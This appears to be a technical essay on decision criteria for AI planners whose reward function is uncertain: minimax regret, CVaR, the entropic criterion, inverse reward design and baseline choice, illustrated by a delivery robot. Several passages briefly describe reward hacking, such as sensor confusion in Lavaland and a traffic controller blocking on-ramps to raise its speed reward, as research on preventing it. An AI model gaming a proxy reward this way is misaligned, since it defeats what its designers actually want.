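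*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI safety argument for minimax regret. Its example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the cheese is elsewhere in at most a share ε of the training mazes, that policy may run to the corner every time. But a policy whose largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε on any later mix of the same mazes. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than ordinary training, though it did not always find a minimax-regret policy.

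The proof relies on the mouse seeing which maze it is in, so that one policy can have zero regret in all of them. The delivery robot cannot see which reward function is right, and the lowest regret it can guarantee is 3.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that worst-case planning can also fail when some situations offer little reward to any policy. If the cheese is out of reach in one maze, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so the criterion ranks them all equally.

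One drawback of regret is that an option the robot rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a route F collects a second parcel and returns 14 under the first nine functions and −30 under the tenth. The largest regrets of A, B, C and F are then 10, 24, 8 and 34. Adding F makes a robot that must pick one route take C instead of A, even though it rejects F.

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early study of decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. Two such axioms distinguish the rules here. One requires that the choice stay the same when a rejected option is removed, and the other that it stay the same when a constant is added to every option's return under one candidate reward function. Worst-case planning satisfies only the first, and minimax regret only the second. Maximizing the posterior mean satisfies both but requires probabilities.

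Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, but in the 1972 preface to *Foundations of Statistics* he listed minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices". TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the regret rule to elected officials who may have to justify a decision afterwards. This seems a fair account of the rule's appeal, but the most defensible choice is not always the best one.

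If probabilities are available, a planner can use the whole distribution of regret. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proposes minimising a combination of the mean and variance of regret. The robot's mean regrets are 3.6 for A, 2.4 for B and 2.6 for C, with variances of 1.44, 51.84 and 3.24. Route A's return has no variance, but its regret does, because it is 4 if one of the first nine functions is right and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore prefers C to A until λ reaches 0.56, compared with 0.11 when it penalises the variance of returns.

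### The cost of computing regret

Xu and Mannor proved that minimax regret is NP-hard to compute when the rewards are uncertain. The difficulty comes from the best achievable return, V*(r), which is the maximum of many linear functions of r. Because a fixed policy's return is linear in r, its regret is convex in r and can reach its maximum at any corner of the set of plausible rewards. With twenty rewards that each lie in an interval, that set has more than a million corners.

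This problem does not arise when there are only a few possible reward functions. The planner computes V*(r) for each one by ordinary planning, then solves a single linear program to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This computation is trivial for the delivery robot.

When R is a continuous region, Regan and Boutilier reduce the work by finding the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in it. Only these can serve as the comparison that makes a policy's regret largest. Their number depends mainly on how many independent parameters the reward function has. With two parameters, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average from about 3 policies to 11. With 64 states, increasing the number of parameters had a much larger effect:

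| Reward parameters | Average number of such policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The hardware is now old, but faster machines would not remove this kind of growth. Regan and Boutilier suggest using a small subset of the policies, which gave close approximations in their tests.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding a deterministic policy that minimizes the largest regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of models, when the models may differ in both rewards and transitions. They also consider preparing several policies in advance and choosing one when the right model becomes known. In their benchmarks, adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. The delivery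 robot needs only A and B to reduce its largest regret from 4 to zero, if it is told which reward function is right before it sets off.

### The entropic criterion

The entropic criterion scores a return X as

−β · log E[exp(−X/β)]

where a small β means strong aversion to risk. Howard and Matheson introduced it to sequential planning in 1972 in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. The score is a certainty equivalent, the sure return that an agent with exponential utility would consider exactly as good as X.

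Adding a sure amount c to X multiplies the expectation by exp(−c/β), which raises the score by c. An agent's caution about a gamble therefore doesn't depend on how many points it already has. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, point out that exponential utility is the only risk-sensitive utility with this property. This holds only if c is the same under every reward function. If returns rise by 30 under the tenth function alone, a robot with β = 2 switches from A to B, as a worst-case planner does.

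With the original returns, the robot takes B when β is above about 162, C when β is between about 6.6 and 162, and A when β is below about 6.6. The score approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β approaches zero.

β is measured in points of return, so the robot becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. At β = 1000, it takes B for a single trip. If it must choose one route for a thousand trips, every return is a thousand times larger, which has the same effect as setting β to 1, and it takes A. If route B's danger were the pothole, the trips' outcomes would be independent. The expected exponentials would then multiply, so the trips' scores would add up and the robot would keep taking B.

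An improbable reward function can still largely determine the score. At β = 1, B would score −6.2 even if the tenth function had a probability of one in a million, and the robot would still prefer A.

### An opponent who pays for changes

Like CVaR, the entropic criterion has a second form, in which an imaginary opponent changes the probabilities from p to q. In this case the opponent pays β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

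score = min over q of { Σ q_i · x_i + β · Σ q_i · log(q_i/p_i) }

To derive this, let Z = Σ p_i · exp(−x_i/β), and define a tilted distribution q* by

q*_i = p_i · exp(−x_i/β) / Z

Taking logs gives log p_i = log q*_i + x_i/β + log Z. If we substitute this into the expression in braces, the returns cancel and what remains is

β · Σ q_i · log(q_i/q*_i) − β · log Z

The first term is β times the divergence of q from q*, which is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The minimum is therefore −β · log Z, the entropic score. This identity is the Donsker-Varadhan formula, and *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) uses it to interpret risk-sensitive planning as robustness.

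At β = 10, the opponent raises the probability of the tenth reward function from 0.10 to 0.23 for route C. This lowers C's mean to 3.68, and adding the opponent's penalty of 0.73 gives C a score of 4.41. The tenth function lowers route B's return more, so the opponent raises that function's probability to 0.65 for B, which scores −1.34.

Unlike CVaR, the exponential criterion sets no fixed limit on how far the opponent can raise a probability, but larger changes carry a larger penalty. The opponent also cannot reduce a positive probability to zero, so a better return under any reward function that the posterior allows improves the score at least slightly. It cannot give weight to a reward function that the posterior rules out, because the penalty would be infinite.

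Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, show that the entropic criterion and CVaR belong to one family. In both, the agent takes a sure amount z now and values the remainder X − z with a concave function u, choosing z to maximise z + E[u(X − z)]. CVaR uses a function with a single kink, and the entropic criterion uses β(1 − exp(−t/β)). The mean-variance criterion also belongs to the family, but only for returns that do not exceed their mean by too much, the same restriction that Baron found.

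### Where the variance approximation fails

Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

score = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low returns. The term κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. For normally distributed returns, κ₃, κ₄ and all later terms are zero, so mean minus variance/(2β) is exact. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use this expansion to relate several ways of scoring a language model's answers with uncertain reward models.

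The robot's returns are far from normal. Stopping after the variance gives these scores:

| β | B, exact | B, variance form | C, exact | C, variance form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 5.16 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | −1.34 | 1.67 | 4.41 | 4.55 |
| 2 | −15.39 | −12.44 | 0.49 | 2.75 |
| 1 | −17.70 | −30.08 | −1.70 | 0.50 |

At β = 1, the variance form scores route B at −30.1, although B never returns less than −20. B's mean would be at least −20 under any probabilities the opponent chose, so no belief about the ten reward functions could justify that score. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an example with ten reward models, two of which give a suspect answer a low score.

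The approximation can be too optimistic or too cautious. At β = 10 and β = 2, it makes both B and C look better than they are because it leaves out the long tail of low returns. Between β = 4.5 and β = 6.6, this changes the robot's choice from A to C. At β = 10, route D has the highest exact score of the four, 5.02, but the variance form gives it 1.77, below A.

Adding more terms does not solve the problem when β is small. At β = 1, the third term subtracts another 263 points from B's score, and the fourth subtracts more than a thousand. For route B, the series converges only if β is above about 7.3.

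Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance form when there are only a few reward models, because a small sample gives poor estimates of the later terms. But the exact formula can be computed from one sum over the same returns, without estimating those terms separately, and its result always lies between the lowest return in the sample and the mean.

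## Inverse reward design and the zero point of a reward function

Every criterion so far takes the reward posterior as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built one from a designer's hand-written reward function, then planned cautiously with it. They found that the result can depend on where each reward function has its zero, a problem that affects most of the criteria.

### A written reward function as evidence

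They call the inference inverse reward design. A designer writes a proxy reward function with certain training environments in mind, and the robot treats it as evidence about the true reward function, not as a definition of it. The key assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward function. With linear features, the probability of writing a proxy v when the true weights are w is

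P(v | w) = exp(k · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

where φ(v) is the list of expected feature totals when the robot follows proxy v in the training environment, and k represents how reliable the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over every proxy the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map has two paths to the goal. One takes 5 minutes on dirt, and the other takes 2 minutes but crosses 3 metres of grass. The penalty is 1 point per minute, and the true penalty per metre of grass is either 2 points or half a point, with equal prior probability. The dirt path returns −5 in both cases, and the grass path returns −8 or −3.5. Suppose also that k = 1 and the designer can write only two proxies, one leading to each path. The designer then writes the dirt-path proxy with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. A robot that receives this proxy should raise its probability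 for the higher grass penalty from 0.50 to 0.84.

The weight of a terrain that does not occur on the training map, such as lava, drops out of the formula because both paths contain zero metres of it. A true penalty of 100 points per metre therefore explains the proxy exactly as well as a penalty of zero, even if the designer's proxy gives lava a weight of zero. Seeing the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

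*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several training environments, with a separate proxy for each. It assumes that the designer writes each proxy independently, given the true reward function, so the likelihoods multiply. This makes the designer's job easier and narrows the posterior, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the reward for a terrain that appears in none of the environments.

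The hard part of the computation is Z(w). Without it, the inference would favour reward functions that give a high reward to everything. But Z(w) is a sum over a huge or infinite set of proxies, each of which requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations:

- They drew a finite sample of proxies, planned with each, and summed over those. It helped to include the candidate w itself in the sum.
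- They replaced the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power k. The robot then infers what it would have inferred from watching k demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces.

### Lavaland

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The robot had to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava, though the designer had never mentioned lava. The experiment had four conditions.

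| Condition | What the robot observes | What goes wrong on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy does not penalise lava |
| Reward hacking | Terrain readings from two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 noisy numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | A reward predictor fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary value |
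| Classifier | The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to label lava as one of the three |

The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. In all four conditions, a robot that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. The results on raw observations were about as good as in the two simpler conditions, but the classifier condition was much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse there because the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference used behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled, and this labelling is a nonlinear transformation of the original features. It therefore had to find a linear reward function that matched both this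 behaviour and the uncertainty about it, and matching the behaviour is considerably easier when the proxy is linear in the raw observations.

One weakness of the measure is that a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of the posterior and the cautious planner, because the literal robot had neither. Caution was probably essential, at least where the prior on the lava weight is centred on zero, because the posterior mean is then zero too. A robot that maximised the mean would drive over lava as readily as the literal one.

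### One worst case per run or one per step

The cautious planner draws a sample of weights from the posterior and maximises the worst return in the sample. This can mean two things. The planner can find the worst reward function for the whole trajectory,

max over trajectories of { min over i of Σ_t w_i · φ(s_t) }

or it can find the worst one separately at each step:

max over trajectories of { Σ_t min over i of w_i · φ(s_t) }

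Taking the worst case at each step is more pessimistic than taking it over the whole trajectory. Suppose a route crosses 3 metres of gravel and 3 metres of sand. One sampled reward function gives gravel a weight of −2 per metre and sand 0, and the other does the reverse. The worst case for the whole route is −6. The per-step worst cases add up to −12, although no reward function in the sample gives that total. The per-step version is easier to compute because each state gets a fixed reward, its lowest in the sample, so ordinary planning methods work. The whole-trajectory version has no such per-state reward and needs a linear program.

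In a preliminary test, the per-step version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the sample was small. If a map has three unfamiliar terrains and each is harmful with an independent probability of 0.1, there is a 68% chance that every terrain has a harmful weight in at least one of twenty samples. To recognise the worst case for a route across all three, however, the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample in which all three weights are harmful, and the chance of that is only 2%.

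This is more a reason to distrust small samples than to prefer per-step minimums. With an accurate posterior, the per-step version would miss useful hedges. For example, if the posterior implies that either gravel or sand is harmful, but not both, a robot can limit its loss by crossing some of each.

### Where the zero lies

A worst-case planner switches from route A to route B if every return under the delivery robot's tenth reward function rises by 30 points, even though the differences between the routes' returns under that function stay the same. CVaR has the same weakness. If the returns under that function rose by 25 points, the three routes would compare as follows.

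| Route | Return under nine functions | Under the tenth, plus 25 | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2, before | CVaR at α = 0.2, after | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 29 | 6.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | −6 | 6.5 | 24 |
| C | 6 | 21 | 7.5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The robot that maximises CVaR switches from A to B, and its ranking of the routes reverses completely. Maximising the mean still selects B, and minimax regret still selects A. The mean-variance criterion does no better than CVaR. Route B now has both the highest mean and the lowest variance, so the criterion selects it for every λ, even though B is still 24 points worse than A under the tenth function.

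The designer's proxy gives no evidence about which zero point is right, although the planner's choices depend on that point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features in the training environment by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged, because the shift multiplies the numerator and Z(w) by the same factor.

(A constant on each step is harmless to the ranking only if all runs last equally long. Otherwise it favours longer or shorter runs, and that is a real change in what the reward function asks for.)

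The remedy is to choose a baseline, some reference behaviour, and subtract its return under each reward function before measuring risk. Any constant then cancels. Unfortunately, the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. With α = 0.2, the robot's CVaR relative to each of its own routes is:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | −10 | −3 | A |
| Route B | −4 | 0 | −2 | B |
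| Route C | −2 | −7 | 0 | C |

The planner chooses whichever route serves as the baseline, because that route always scores exactly zero relative to itself, while each alternative scores below zero under some reward function. In the worst-case version, given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a planner choosing between the baseline and one other action takes the other only when it is better under every reward function in the sample.

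They compared three baselines.

The first is the initial state. Its features count as zero, so a robot that is very unsure about everything else tends to stay where it is.

The second is the average feature totals from the training environment, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to what the designer saw.

The third is the log of a normalising constant, c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i · φ(ξ)) dξ, over all trajectories ξ. It measures how much reward is available under each reward function. For the robot's three routes, it is 8.14 under the first nine functions and 4.00 under the tenth, very close to the best achievable returns of 8 and 4. Subtracting it from the return therefore gives almost exactly the negative of the regret. A robot that maximises CVaR with this baseline switches from A to C at α = 0.29, compared with α = 0.5 for the original returns.

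The training baseline did best. They attribute this to the test maps resembling the training maps apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a path similar to one it would have taken in training. They expect the right baseline to vary with the situation, which seems correct. The evidence for the training baseline is also weak, because they used the comparison to pick a planner and then evaluated that planner on the same kinds of map.

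Subtracting a baseline can change which plan is chosen only if the baseline's return is uncertain. For the delivery robot, the first two baselines, standing still and driving a tested route, both avoid the unfamiliar ground. Each one's return is therefore the same under all ten reward functions, and subtracting it doesn't change the robot's choice.

Definitions of misalignment can also depend on the zero point. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning updates wherever the proxy is likely to be wrong, and measures a policy's misalignment by the average absolute gap between proxy and true reward in the states and actions it visits. Suppose the proxy reward minus the true reward is 0 at every step of one path and −5 at every step of another path of the same length. Adding 5 to the proxy everywhere changes these gaps to 5 and 0. The second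 path now has the lower measured misalignment, although the proxy still ranks the two paths as before.

### Matching the scales

A baseline fixes the zero of each reward function but not its unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that an expected value depends on how differences compare across theories, not on absolute levels, so averaging over reward functions requires only the unit. Variance penalties and tail averages require both the unit and the zero.

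Inverse reward design provides some information about the unit of reward. Its likelihood contains the product of k and w, so a designer who reliably picks the better behaviour is evidence of larger weights. But doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling k, so the robot can use this evidence only if it knows how error-prone the designer is. For lava, the scale comes entirely from the prior.

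The philosophical literature on comparing theories of value offers a statistical answer. The normalisation paper starts from the principle that theories someone finds equally credible should have equal say in the decision. It rejects the simplest method, giving every theory the same range from best option to worst. Someone might have 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values are bounded by ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. Equal ranges would make one lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, so this person could not lie to a murderer to save their family.

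The paper's preferred method gives every theory the same variance across options. One argument for it is geometric. If there are n options, a theory is a point in n-dimensional space, and the theories that value all options equally form a line. Such theories have no influence on any choice, so the distance from that line is a natural measure of influence. To find the distance, subtract the theory's mean from each of its values. The shortest path to the line runs at right angles to it, and its length is

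√( Σ (x_i − mean)² )

This is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. The argument assumes straight-line distance. With other measures of distance, the same reasoning supports equal ranges or equal average deviations from the median. A second argument, based on voting power weighted by how much each theory has at stake, also leads to equal variance.

For the delivery robot, this means subtracting the three routes' average score under each reward function and dividing by their standard deviation, which is 1.63 under the first nine functions and 9.98 under the tenth. The scores of A, B and C become −1.22, 1.22 and 0 under the first nine, and 1.07, −1.34 and 0.27 under the tenth. At α = 0.2, the robot now takes C. The paper treats subtracting the average as optional, which is correct when the robot averages over reward functions, but under CVaR the subtraction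 amounts to choosing the average route as the baseline.

The method also shrinks the danger on route B to about the size of an ordinary delay. To avoid this, the paper recommends averaging the variance over all the decisions someone might face, so that some decisions can matter more than others. If only one trip in a hundred involved unfamiliar ground, and the routes returned 4, 8 and 6 under every reward function on the other trips, the tenth function's standard deviation would be 1.91. Route B would then score −6.99 under that function instead of −1.34.

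Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, brought the method to sequential decisions. Their agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ_i C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

Here C_i is the credence in theory i, Q_i(s, a) is the expected return from action a in state s under theory i, μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i over the actions available in state s, and σ_i² is the variance of Q_i around μ_i(s), averaged over the states the agent visits. The variance and the policy depend on each other, but both stabilized in the paper's grid-world experiments.

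The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that under equal variance, adding an exact copy of an existing option changes the variances and so can change the decision. Equal ranges don't have this problem. If the robot listed route A twice, the two standard deviations would change from 1.63 to 1.66 and from 9.98 to 9.80.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a more serious objection. In his example, someone finds two theories equally likely and is about to hear an argument that will raise the probability of one of them to 60%. If the argument favours the first theory, they will choose between an option worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and an option worth 4 on both. If it favours the second theory, the 5 and the 1 swap places. With only two options, equalising the theories' variances gives both the same stake, so the person follows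 whichever theory is then more likely and takes the option worth 5 on it. This plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average by either theory, while always taking the other option is worth 4. Normalising over a wider set of options can avoid this result, but Gustafsson replies that the variance may then be undefined for theories with no upper or lower limit on value.

A robot's designer can often avoid this problem by using a unit that the candidate reward functions share. A commenter on the blog post suggests giving one dollar the same value under every theory. The delivery robot's reward functions all subtract 1 point per minute and add 10 per delivery, and dividing by standard deviations would discard that information. Statistical normalisation makes more sense when the candidates have no common unit, for instance when they come from separately trained reward models.

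### Subtracting variance and asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones. Suppose one of the delivery robot's nine harmless reward functions gives each metre of the unfamiliar ground a weight of +2. Route B then returns 36 under that function and has a mean of 8, twice the return of A. A robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 still takes A, because none of the gain falls in the worst fifth of cases.

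They expected that solving this would depend on asking the designer follow-up questions. With the pot of gold included, a robot that learned the right reward function before setting off would have a mean return of 10.4. Its CVaR at α = 0.2 would be 6, compared with 4 for taking A without asking, so the answer would be useful to a cautious robot too.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that shows the designer a small set of reward functions and asks which leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. In its example, Alice wants an agent to book cheap flights, and would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best flight is a $7 daytime nonstop. Once her proxy reward selects it, she stops refining the proxy, without noticing that it doesn't penalise overnight flights. The agent can then offer her two reward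 functions, one that would pick an $8 daytime flight and one that would pick a $6 overnight flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the first function shows that she prefers not to fly overnight.

The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain even if the true reward function were known. Subtracting that part keeps the method from choosing questions whose answers are uncertain only because the designer would answer at random. In tests with simulated designers, small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. However, the agent planned with the posterior mean, without any risk aversion. It also could not learn the weight of a feature that was absent from the training environment, such as lava,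 because questions set in that environment reveal nothing about the feature.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addressed both gaps. The robot groups the environments it meets in use into batches, asks a question about each environment in a batch, and carries the updated posterior over to the next batch. Until it has the answers, it plans cautiously. Liampas tested two ways of doing this. One used the lowest reward at each step across 10 or 100 sampled reward functions, and the other used the mean reward in each state minus 1 or 100 times its variance. Subtracting 1 times the variance gave the best combination of reward and certainty.

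Adding up this per-state variance greatly understates the risk of a long route, because the same weight applies to every metre, so the errors never cancel. Each metre of the delivery robot's unfamiliar ground has a variance of 0.36, which adds up to 5.04 over the 14 metres of route B, but the variance of the return is 70.56. Penalizing the per-state variance instead of the variance of the return raises the λ at which the robot abandons B from 0.003 to 0.06, and the λ at which it moves from C to A from 0.11 to 0.56. The per-step minimum, by contrast, exaggerates the risk of a long route.

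With a single training environment, the robot came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never identified the reward function exactly. With batches of five environments, it identified the function exactly after 30 questions, and with batches of ten, after 10. When each new batch introduced new features, it needed about 40. A program that knew the true reward function gave the answers, as in the experiments by Mindermann and colleagues, so the robot may need to ask real designers more questions.

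The cautious planner did less well. While the posterior was still wide, it chose routes with much less variance but also much less reward, and sometimes stayed near the start. Liampas calls this blindness to success. The cautious planner caught up with the planner that maximised the mean only when the answers had removed nearly all the uncertainty.

This does not show that the caution was useless. When the posterior is right, maximising the mean also minimises average regret, so comparing average regret is bound to make caution look worse, just as counting contacts with lava is bound to make it look better. Neither experiment measured the trade-off a designer would want to know about, between how often a robot suffered a severe loss and how much reward it gave up to avoid one.

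Asking questions can shorten the period in which the robot needs to be cautious, but it can't replace caution, because the robot has to act before the answer arrives. Questions work best when they concern behaviour the robot is likely to choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human comparisons between the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy and that of a trusted reference policy. It then corrects the proxy only where it gave too high a reward. For example, a traffic controller rewarded for average speed might block the on-ramps to a motorway, and a comparison with ordinary traffic control would expose the fault.

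### Choosing a baseline

Behaviour alone cannot reveal the zero point, but a designer could also say whether a delivery by route A is just as satisfactory if the unfamiliar ground turns out to be fragile as if it turns out to be harmless. If it is, A should have the same return under all ten reward functions, and adding 25 to the tenth is a mistake.

The choice of zero point depends on what kind of loss the designer wants to prevent, so no experiment can settle it. Someone who is liable for damage would probably compare the robot's behaviour with leaving it switched off. A designer who has approved the tested behaviour might want to avoid doing worse than that, and one who mainly fears missed opportunities should compare with the best available route, which means measuring regret. Brown and colleagues' planner compares with the behaviour of a human demonstrator.

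Lavaland was too easy to test whether a baseline serves the aim it was chosen for, because a path like those in training was nearly always available. A better experiment would include maps with no such path, maps where standing still is dangerous, and maps where the new terrain is valuable. It would measure the return under the true reward function as well as contact with lava. If the training baseline still did best on maps that were not used to select it, it would be a reasonable default. If the best baseline varied with the kind of map, designers would have to choose one for each task.

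## Computing a policy when only the reward is uncertain

After choosing a criterion and a baseline, a designer still needs to find a policy that scores well. For the delivery robot, this takes three short calculations. But a grid of 3,600 cells with four actions in each has 4^3600 deterministic policies, too many to score one by one. When only the reward function is uncertain, most of the criteria become standard optimisation problems over the occupancy measure u, which a planner can solve without enumerating the policies.

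### Why the problem stays convex

Suppose the planner knows the transition probabilities and has N sampled reward functions, where r_k has probability p_k. It scores a policy by its expected return under each reward function, x_k = r_k · u.

Every x_k is linear in u, and the possible values of u form a polytope. A criterion that is concave in the returns x_1 to x_N is therefore also concave in u, so any local maximum is global. The mean, the mean minus a variance penalty, CVaR, the worst case and the entropic score are all concave in the returns, but VaR is not.

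The planner works with u rather than the action probabilities because the expected return isn't concave in the action probabilities. The probability of reaching a later state multiplies the probability of choosing an action there.

Each x_k is an average over chance events, so the criterion penalises only reward uncertainty. If the danger on route B came from the pothole, the planner would treat B as a certain 5.2. Penalising chance events too makes most of these problems much harder.

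### Visits as holdings

Let m be the mean reward for each state and action, and S the covariance matrix of those rewards under the posterior. A policy's return then has mean m · u and variance uᵀSu, and the mean-variance planner solves

maximise m · u − λ · uᵀSu

subject to Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · u(s′, a′) for every state s, and u ≥ 0

where p₀ is the distribution over starting states and the sum on the right runs over every previous state s′ and action a′. This is Markowitz's quadratic program with visits as the holdings and rewards as the asset returns. There is even a budget, because the discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The main difference is that an investor can buy any asset directly, while a robot cannot sort parcels in the depot without first going there. The program is convex because uᵀSu is a variance and so can never be negative.

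For the large grid, S would have about 200 million entries. If the reward is linear in features, the planner needs only the covariance matrix of the weights, because the variance depends on u only through the feature totals. The delivery robot has one uncertain weight, with variance 0.36, so a route's variance is 0.36 times the square of the number of metres of unfamiliar ground it crosses.

The solution may be to choose between routes at random. At λ = 0.1, C scores 4.1 and A scores 4, but taking C with probability 0.56 and A with probability 0.44 scores 4.28.

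### A quantile under a normal posterior

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied planners that maximise a quantile of the return. They found that some versions of the problem can be solved efficiently, while others are "highly intractable". In the standard solvable case, the posterior over rewards is normal and the transition probabilities are known.

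If the rewards are jointly normal, the return r · u is normal too, with mean m · u and standard deviation √(uᵀSu). It is at least y with probability 1 − α exactly when

y ≤ m · u − c · √(uᵀSu)

where c is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a tail of α, about 1.64 for α = 0.05. The right-hand side is the VaR. The square root is the length of the vector S^½u, and length is a convex function, so the VaR is concave in u as long as c is positive, which means α below one half. Maximising it is a second-order cone program: a linear program with the added condition that the length of some vector stay below a linear expression. Commercial solvers handle such programs well. Raising c to 2.06 gives the CVaR at the same α.

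Suppose the delivery robot replaced its ten reward functions by a normal distribution with the same mean weight, −0.2, and the same variance. At α = 0.05, the VaR would be −8.6 for B and 0.1 for C. The true values are −20 and −4, so the normal posterior makes both routes look much safer than they are.

*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Nguyen, Lisser and Singh, 2022) drops the assumption of normality. If the planner knows only the mean and covariance of the rewards, and guards against every distribution that has them, the problem is still a second-order cone program, but with a larger c. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives c = 4.36 at α = 0.05. The scores of B and C fall to −31.4 and −8.1, which are now below the true quantiles because the planner has to be more cautious when the shape of the distribution is unknown.

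Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, study the intermediate case, where the true distribution lies within a set distance of a reference distribution that is normal or similar to normal. They prove that guarding against every distribution within that distance is equivalent to planning with the reference distribution at a smaller α. A designer who distrusts the posterior can therefore use the ordinary program and lower α.

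### Why a quantile over samples is hard

None of this helps when the posterior is a list of samples. With 100 equally likely reward functions and α = 0.05, a policy's VaR is its sixth-lowest return, because the five lowest are ignored. If we knew which five samples to ignore, we could maximise the lowest of the other 95 returns with one linear program. But there are about 75 million ways to choose five samples out of 100, and about 10^85 ways to choose 50 out of 1,000.

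There is probably no method that can always avoid searching the many combinations. Their number alone does not prove this, but Brown and colleagues credit Delage and Mannor with the result that optimising VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) also cites them for the hardness of the percentile criterion.

CVaR depends on the same five samples but avoids this difficulty. It is the average of the five lowest returns, which equals the smallest average return over all choices of five samples. This is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. VaR is the maximum, over all ways of discarding five samples, of the lowest remaining return, and taking a maximum does not preserve concavity. This is also why VaR had two separate peaks when the robot divided its trips between routes B and E.

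### BROIL

Brown and colleagues applied the CVaR formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev to occupancy measures in a method they call Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL. It maximises the same mixture of mean and CVaR that Lobo and colleagues used for uncertain transitions. With κ as the weight on CVaR (the BROIL papers put their weight, λ, on the mean, so κ = 1 − λ), the program is

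maximise (1 − κ) · Σ_k p_k · x_k + κ · [ z − (1/α) · Σ_k p_k · y_k ]

subject to y_k ≥ z − x_k and y_k ≥ 0 for every k, with the same flow constraints on u

Here y_k is the shortfall of the return below z under reward function k. The objective and constraints are linear, so the planner can solve the program in polynomial time. For the large grid with 2,000 sampled reward functions, the program has 16,401 variables. The version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfall term, which would let the solver improve the objective without limit. The main text has the correct sign. The entropic criterion could replace CVaR, but the program would then be convex and no longer linear.

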